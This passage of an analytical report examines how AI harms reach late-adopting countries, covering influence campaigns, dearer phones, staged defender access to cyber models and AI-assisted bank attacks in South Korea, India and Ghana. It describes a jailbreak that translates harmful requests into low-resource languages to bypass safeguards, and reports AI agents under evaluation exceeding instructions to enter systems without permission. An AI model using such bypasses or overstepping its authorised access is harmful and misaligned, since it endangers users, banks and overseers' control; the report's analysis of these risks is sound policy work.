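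A headteacher in Lima could receive a false instruction by email without ever having used a chatbot. People without internet access can encounter the same propaganda in a newspaper or on the radio. Lautman describes a separate investigation, published in July 2026, into a Russian influence network called Politology. Investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated the network's activities in the Central African Republic, one of the world's poorest countries. They didn't establish what he used the subscriptions for or whether the subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark.

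OpenAI could ban the accounts, but it couldn't have stopped the operators from using an open-weight model. OpenAI's report may help more than the bans did, because Peru's education ministry can now tell schools to check unusual instructions by phone, even if few Peruvian teachers use AI.

### Safeguards that work less well in some languages

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of this training is in English. A model may therefore handle Zulu well enough to answer a dangerous request that it would have refused in English.

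In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 other languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, but with 53 percent in Zulu and 43 percent in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried each request in four languages with little training data, including those two, would have succeeded with 79 percent of them.

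GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers have had three years to respond. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a more recent test, from 2025, that covered more kinds of harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise with government bodies from countries including Japan, Kenya and France. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

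The safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied by language and by type of harm. The grader's unreliability could be a more lasting problem, because a company that checks its Telugu safeguards with a grader that judges Telugu badly may not find out that they are failing. Neither study tested today's best closed models, so the size of the gap at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

AI with weak safeguards can harm the people who use it. A Swahili-speaking teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide may get advice that the same chatbot would refuse to give in English. Adopting AI late helps only if developers fix the safeguards in the meantime. Like Facebook in Myanmar, they have little commercial reason to hurry for a small, poor market.

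Weaker safeguards in some languages can also harm people who don't use AI. A criminal who speaks only English can translate a request into Zulu and the answer back into English, so weak safeguards in Zulu endanger people in every country, including those whose own language is well protected. This may not add much to the overall danger, since a skilled criminal could instead download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The translation trick matters more for criminals who lack that skill, or for harms that only the strongest closed models can help with.

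### Dearer phones

AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and phones use memory made in the same factories. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity, according to the market research company IDC, so phone makers have to pay more for what is left. Memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap phone, and a company that makes very little profit on each one can't absorb the increase.

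IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million smartphones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). These phones' share of all smartphones would fall from 42 percent to 19 percent. Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier.

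Some of the missing 353 million phones will still be sold, but at prices that take them out of the category, such as a phone that used to cost $190 and now costs $220. The forecast is also unstable, since IDC's previous figure for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). But the shortage is already measurable. Worldwide smartphone shipments were 20 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as Pham (2026) reports in *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% as memory costs push up prices*.

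Higher phone prices matter most to people who don't yet have a phone. More than 3.4 billion people don't use mobile internet, and over 90 percent of them live within range of a mobile broadband signal, according to GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. In Africa, 92 percent of people have coverage but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) finds that most people who own an internet-enabled phone go on to use mobile internet, so buying a phone is the decisive step for many people who don't use it yet.

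At the end of 2025, a basic internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of their average monthly income. In sub-Saharan Africa, it cost the poorest fifth 76 percent. If a family in that group saved a hypothetical 5 percent of its income each month, it would need about 15 months to buy one. A hypothetical 50 percent price rise would extend that to about 23 months, delaying the family's internet access even if it never gave up.

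The wait could be longer for families who can't save or borrow more. IDC doesn't expect prices to ease until the second half of 2028, and other forecasts put it in 2029 or 2030. Someone who planned to buy a phone in late 2026 and waits for prices to fall could be offline for two more years, about as long as the Global South lags behind the North in using AI.

Nobody has yet reliably measured how many people the shortage has kept offline. GSMA reports that 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024, but memory prices began to climb steeply only late that year, so something else must explain most of the slowdown. The 2026 figure will be a better test of the shortage's effect. GSMA's members sell mobile data, so they benefit if governments and chipmakers follow its advice to make phones cheaper.

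GSMA and its partners plan to test $40 smartphones in six African countries, and GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* urges governments to remove taxes and import duties on cheap 4G phones. Second-hand phones could also help. Before the shortage, GSMA calculated that almost 1.6 billion people who have coverage but don't use it could afford a $30 phone, but it now considers that price unachievable.

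AI is therefore lengthening the adoption lag for people it hasn't reached yet. As with Country B, this gives them more time to adapt, but only to harm from AI use, and only if their officials learn from other countries. Meanwhile, they miss out on everything else a phone can do.

### Benefits without use, and the protection of having little to attack

People can also benefit from AI without using it. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-produced monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, who needed only a basic phone to receive them. A farmer who plants after an early shower can lose the seed if the rain then stops, so a few weeks' notice of the monsoon is valuable. In a randomised trial across 250 Indian villages, Burlig and colleagues found that farmers changed how much they planted after receiving a monsoon forecast made with an older method. The AI forecasts could well have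 a similar effect.

Medicines found with AI can travel even further, because patients don't need to use AI or know that it was involved. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Trials later found that it reduced deaths, and in January 2022 the World Health Organization strongly recommended it for severely ill patients. But patents kept cheap copies out of many countries, so even this kind of benefit can reach poor people late.

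If AI leads to a malaria vaccine or hardier crops, the gains for people who never use it could outweigh all the harms described here, and slowing AI down would delay those gains. But the gains don't cancel out the harms, because the people saved by a new medicine are usually not the ones who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam.

Attackers also have fewer targets in places with few digital systems. Hackers can't lock a clinic's paper records, and a fraudster abroad can't take cash kept at home. But paper records get lost, cash gets stolen, and families without mobile money have a harder time when someone falls ill. The protection is also incomplete, because people who are offline may depend on a bank or power company that is online. Much of it disappears as soon as people connect, when they have the least experience of what can go wrong.

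| Route | Kind of harm | Does using little AI protect people? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced work | Both, since foreign clients and local employers can each replace staff with AI | Not if foreign clients automate | Good that AI raises output per worker; weak that it has cut jobs in the Philippines or India |
| Fraud | Without use | No, but having no phone or digital money does | Good that losses have risen; weak on AI's share of them |
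| Influence campaigns | Without use | No | Good that a campaign using AI reached a wide public; weak that AI made much difference |
| Weaker safeguards in some languages | Both | Only from bad advice to local users | Good for older models; weak for the newest ones and for actual harm |
| Dearer phones | Without use | No, and people without a phone lose most | Strong for higher prices and falling shipments; moderate that people will connect later |

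## Did early access for defenders protect late adopters from the AI cyberattacks of 2026?

Early access for defenders probably did little to protect banks in South Korea, India and Ghana from the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. In South Korea, where the evidence is best, the attackers mainly used models that anyone can download and found familiar kinds of weakness in the banks' own systems. Months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had given selected defenders their best models for finding software flaws, but those defenders spent much of their effort on software used worldwide, such as operating systems and web browsers.

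These programmes were a form of staged access, and the attacks followed within months. Together they are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether staged access gives people outside the chosen group time to adapt.

### Who got the models first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Criminals would value the same skill, so the company didn't release the model to the public. Instead, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All 11 launch partners are based in the United States. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source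 software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

Some British organisations also got early access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April, and British banks received it at the end of the month, according to Computer Weekly. Banks elsewhere had to react from outside the programme. TechCentral described South Africa's big banks as "scrambling" to work out what the model meant for their defences. In Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*, a South Korean member of parliament complained that Britain had access and South Korea did not.

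OpenAI gave more people access. In late April it released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Security workers who prove their identity can get a version that refuses less often through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 7 May the company added an even more permissive model for a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), Nextgov/FCW reports that OpenAI said it preferred this approach to limiting such abilities to "a very small group of approved partners". In June OpenAI began letting security companies use the version for verified defenders in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber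 model* (2026).

Anthropic's partners had a much shorter lead than the secrecy around Mythos suggests. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent of the AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent. The public could use GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI's safeguards were then the main barrier to misuse.

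On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't name the organisations or the countries, but it estimates that for most of the organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing this way is sensible if places are scarce, but it favours big companies and their suppliers. A bank in Accra with two million customers would have to depend on the chosen companies having made the software it uses.

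### What the defenders fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In an update that day, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

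Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and this work went more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it reported to them, or 14 percent. Including less serious flaws, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports, or 6 percent.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His first point is a little harsh, since the figures on fixes come from the first weeks of a process that normally allows 90 days. Many maintainers are volunteers, though, and Anthropic acknowledged that some had asked it to send reports more slowly because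 they couldn't keep up.

A late adopter can benefit from this work without belonging to the programme or having heard of Mythos. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use, and it could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The software's maintainers have fixed the flaw, so a bank customer in Ghana whose phone depends on wolfSSL is safer once the phone gets the update.

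A fix doesn't help people who never install it, and it can hurt them, because attackers can learn about the flaw when the fix is published. There are also more fixes to install. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the number of critical flaws published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, though they caution that AI isn't the only reason. A small bank with two IT staff now has about twice as many urgent notices to deal with.

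### Access depended on the US government

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check people's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

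The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then it had let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still discussing when its international partners could regain access. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that the American group included more than 100 organisations.

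South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, had joined Glasswing only ten days before the order. In May, according to DigitalToday's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*, White House opposition to a larger programme had made South Korea's prospects uncertain. The Korea Times (2026) reported on 3 June that KISA had been admitted after weeks of lobbying. The order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview, so KISA may have lost little. Still, a foreign defender could lose early access on a Friday evening because of an unrelated dispute in Washington, so a country that relies on such access needs a plan for doing without it.

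Anthropic widened access again on 21 August, when its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that large business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code but could not give it other instructions. On 6 October, after the attacks on South Korean banks had begun, the company opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

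### The attacks

Most of what we know about the attackers' tools comes from South Korea. Vehent (2026) reports in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The attackers had obtained sensitive records in bulk. CrowdStrike, one of Anthropic's launch partners, identified ARTEX from files on the attackers' computers. ARTEX is an open-source system, released in July 2026, that directs a team of AI agents to test an organisation's security by trying to break in. Its users choose which AI model to run it with.

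In mid-November India's government computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks and at technology companies that support government-linked payments. CERT-In gave no total, but The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's cybercrime centre put them at several crore, or tens of millions of rupees. Earlier in November CERT-In had linked a wave of attacks on financial firms to a group that used ARTEX and similar tools.

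CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents "under research and evaluation" had gone beyond their instructions and entered Indian systems without permission. Such harm can occur before a model's release, so India's officials could hardly have prepared for it by watching the models the public was using.

On Friday 27 November, mobile banking apps in Ghana and the menus that customers with basic phones reach by dialling a code stopped working. Many people couldn't get at their money. The disruption affected Access Bank, GCB Bank, First Atlantic Bank, Fidelity Bank and Stanbic Bank, according to *Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. On Sunday the Bank of Ghana, the country's central bank, temporarily cut the daily limits on bank accounts and mobile money, and set new limits for mobile money agents. It also told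 banks to stay open longer for customers who needed to move larger sums.

| Date in 2026 | Defenders' access | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces early access to Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | |
| 7 May | OpenAI adds a more permissive model for defenders of critical infrastructure | |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations | |
| 12–30 June | A US order suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
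| July | | ARTEX appears |
| 21 August | Anthropic's large business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 | |
| Late September to early October | | Seven South Korean financial institutions disclose breaches |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access to verified professionals | |
| Mid-November | | CERT-In warns of unauthorised payments in India |
| 27 November | | Banking services fail in Ghana |

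### What Ghana's central bank said

The Bank of Ghana blamed "agent swarm" attacks, in which several AI agents work together on an intrusion, according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026). But GCB Bank had told customers that it was carrying out system maintenance, and other banks had mentioned technical problems. The central bank may well be right, since it can see reports from every institution. However, it named the cause within days, before its investigation was finished, and any regulator would rather blame a sophisticated new enemy than weak defences. ARTEX is only one of several such tools, so the attackers in Ghana may have used something else.

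On 3 December Elhanan Owureku Asare, who runs the Bank of Ghana's work on financial technology, said that some institutions had recorded more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in about a day. He called the situation a "global tech pandemic", according to the New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Automated programs probe banks all the time, so the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts those institutions record on a normal day.

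The central bank found no indication that the attacks had compromised customers' deposits, as the Ghanaian Times reported in allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). Asare later promised that institutions would bear any losses and asked customers to report withdrawals they hadn't made, so officials hadn't ruled out theft. Even if no deposits were stolen, a trader who couldn't pay a supplier that weekend was harmed. This could happen to someone who had never used AI but relied on mobile money, one of the best-known successes of late adoption.

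### Could withholding the best models have stopped the attacks?

Holding back Mythos couldn't have prevented the South Korean breaches, because the attackers didn't need it. According to Vehent, they mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, an open-weight model that he considers mid-tier, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Security engineers have been reporting the same kinds of weaknesses for twenty years. Speaking more generally in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that such tools do what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets, and that "we know how to defend against this stuff".

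Attackers also had a financial reason to use weaker models than Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the computing for a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, but as little as $50 to $100 with a cheap model such as DeepSeek or Grok. A gang could try a hundred banks with the cheap model for the same price as one with Mythos. The cheap model would fail more often, but maybe not much more often against old and common weaknesses.

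In Commey's formula, *λ* is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. Here it was so high that early access had almost no chance of getting protection in place first, however long the window lasted. Nobody could suspend the attackers' accounts either, as OpenAI did with the Russian propagandists, because a downloaded model doesn't require an account. The "mid-tier" models weren't weak. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking in Barry's comparison, only six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

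Withholding Mythos may still have prevented worse attacks. An attacker with access to it might have used flaws that nobody else knew about and that no update fixed. The analysts describe no such flaws in these attacks. That is consistent with withholding having worked, but equally consistent with attackers having no reason to use new flaws while old ones were so easy to find.

We may soon get better evidence. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If attacks using unknown flaws then become common, the delay will look more valuable, at least to organisations that used it to fix their systems.

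### Could early access have helped the banks defend themselves?

A bank that had searched its own systems with a strong model in June might have found its weaknesses before the attackers did. Landolt and colleagues' game models this situation, and losses fall when the defender is one model ahead. But in the game, the defender with early access is also the target. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* lists the South Korean members as KISA, Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the phone company SK Telecom, none of which is a bank. KISA could pass on warnings and advice, but it couldn't use its access to Mythos to fix seven institutions' systems.

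Fixing shared software first, as the programme did, was also poorly suited to stopping these attacks. One repair to an operating system protects every bank that installs it. But the South Korean weaknesses were in services that the institutions ran for their own customers and staff, and in India the attackers abused companies' own records and approval procedures. No American company could have repaired those. In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) described specialised financial software as a partial protection, since attackers find it harder to study than open-source code. It warned that such protections were likely to erode quickly, and in South Korea they seem to have failed within five months.

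The banks probably didn't need Mythos either. Anthropic notes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. Its business customers fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks with an ordinary public model. They were that fast mostly because they were working on their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. If a mid-tier model could find the weaknesses in South Korea, the defenders could presumably have found them with a similar model.

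That supports Altman's argument, because public releases had made useful tools available to any bank that could pay for them. It also suggests that such tools are not enough, because the bank still has to keep paying someone to run the search, decide which results matter and change a system that customers are using.

### Why was South Korea hit first?

South Korea is an early adopter of AI, and its government started preparing quickly, so it should have been among the last countries to suffer if late adopters were simply more exposed. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the science ministry asked about 30,000 companies to check their security, according to DigitalToday. It sent companies further guidance on 30 April. DigitalToday separately reported that some South Korean companies and institutions were also in OpenAI's programme by early May.

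The ministry was responding to an announcement about a model that hardly anyone in South Korea could use. Its response is decent evidence that published test results can give a government a usable warning without a public release. But seven institutions still disclosed breaches less than six months later, and noticing a danger within a week helps little if repairs take a year.

South Korea may have been an attractive target because it adopts technology early, so it has more money in digital accounts and more online services to attack than Ghana. It may also have been the first to report attacks without being the first to suffer them. Attacks on a country with good investigators and strict disclosure rules will appear in the news sooner than attacks on one where a bank can pass off a breach as maintenance. We can therefore infer little about how vulnerable each of the three countries was from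 the order in which their attacks were reported.

The Global South is about two to two and a half years behind the North in using AI, but AI-assisted attacks disrupted Ghana's banks about two months after the South Korean disclosures. Even if different people with different tools carried out the two sets of attacks, the delay in harm was much shorter than the delay in use. This matches the worked example's prediction for harm that doesn't depend on a society's own use of AI.

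Ghana had more than seven months to prepare, counting from the announcement of Mythos, which was longer than South Korea had. For the last two of those months, it could also see what had happened in Seoul. Two months is too short to rebuild a bank's systems, but it is enough time to decide in advance which limits to impose in an emergency and to tell customers about them.

### How well could each country respond?

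These attacks leave defenders little time to improvise. CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time between an attacker's first entry and the damage from days to a few hours. The FBI reported that some attackers using ARTEX gained high-level access within three hours of choosing a target. A bank that reviews unusual payments every morning could lose money overnight.

South Korea had the most documented preparation of the three countries, with a national agency, a ministry that could reach 30,000 companies, and large technology firms of its own. It still had gaps. When the member of parliament complained about Mythos, the government was facing criticism that its longer-term plan for security technology wouldn't start until after 2027.

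India's strength was in investigation. CERT-In traced the unauthorised payments to a pattern across several kinds of organisation and published advice that other countries can use, but only after the payments had gone out. India also had an earlier lesson about shared suppliers. In July 2024, criminals didn't need AI to attack one technology company that served hundreds of small rural banks, leaving customers of nearly 300 institutions unable to withdraw cash or pay digitally.

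Ghana's central bank took two days to impose its limits. Like Brazil's night-time limit on transfers, they reduce how much a thief can take even if nobody notices the theft in progress. Brazil had its limit in place before voice cloning became a serious threat, whereas Ghana acted after the disruption. The limits also make large payments harder, especially for people who live far from a branch. A farmer who needs to pay for a lorry-load of fertiliser may have to travel to town.

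It would be wrong to rank the three countries by damage, because they faced different attacks and reported different things. They also don't share a measure of a good response. Ghana quickly contained an attack, but FinDev Gateway, a site for people who provide financial services to the poor, cites an IMF finding that many developing countries lack a cybersecurity strategy or rules specific to the financial sector. The emergency limits took two days, while writing such rules and training people to enforce them could take years. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) predicted in April that models like Mythos would put these countries further behind.

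### Would it help to extend access to poorer countries?

FinDev Gateway also said in April that it was unclear whether Glasswing would protect small lenders and mobile money companies. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach "much further", and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. It didn't say whether any of the 150 organisations it had just admitted were in India or Ghana.

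The simplest proposal is to let more banks use the models directly. Since October a bank in Accra has been able to apply, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove their identity and meet security requirements. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. For the highest level of access, Anthropic reviews every new organisation together with the US government. These precautions against misuse are reasonable, but they will tend to exclude places with weak institutions, which are often the places that most need help.

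A bank also needs people who can use direct access. An understaffed bank with a free account could find 400 flaws and have nobody to fix them. Aldasoro and colleagues expect demand for training and other support to rise, and cite research that found firms resist cyber risk best when they combine AI tools with in-house skills.

Access through a security company looks more promising for small banks. Anthropic now accepts applications from companies that want to use its models on a customer's systems and give the customer a report or repaired code. The bank never gets access to the model, so the risk of misuse is lower, and the security company supplies the skilled staff. OpenAI's partner programme could work similarly. But the bank still has to pay, and security companies have more to gain from serving banks in London than in Tamale. Donors could pay for the service, or a central bank could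 hire one company to check every small lender it supervises.

Paying for repairs to open-source software has the widest reach. Anthropic's fund of $35 million in model credits for such repairs, announced in August, could help any country that uses the software and installs the updates, without anyone having to choose which countries deserve help. The fund would have done little about weaknesses in a bank's own services, and credits don't give overworked volunteers more time.

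The IMF puts less weight on access to the models. It recommends sharing information across borders, building up the skills of supervisors in poorer countries, and limiting how far a successful attack can spread. In May it wrote that "temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses". After the autumn's attacks, that advice looks sound. If Ghana's regulators had received details of the South Korean attacks and a checklist in early October, they could have started work seven weeks before their own banks went down. Sharing that information would have cost almost nothing and wouldn't have required anyone in Ghana to have a frontier model.

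### Who would hear about a weakness in encryption?

Banks everywhere also depend on the same few methods of encryption, so a flaw in one of them could affect every country at once. If an American AI company's research found such a flaw, every program that used the method would have to change. Fixing one piece of software, as the maintainers of wolfSSL did, wouldn't be enough.

The company would probably tell the US government about the flaw first. In June Anthropic promised to join a US government clearinghouse for software flaws and to let US agencies test its strongest models before release. If the company told no other government, every other country would depend on the United States to pass on the warning. The National Security Agency both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep the flaw secret. But if the company told 190 governments, some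 would probably leak the details and others might exploit the flaw.

The company could take a middle course by informing the organisations that set international encryption standards, or a small group of central banks, and giving everyone else a date by which to be ready for a change. A central bank in Accra can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, but it can ask its banks now to list where they use each kind of encryption, so they can replace one quickly if they have to.
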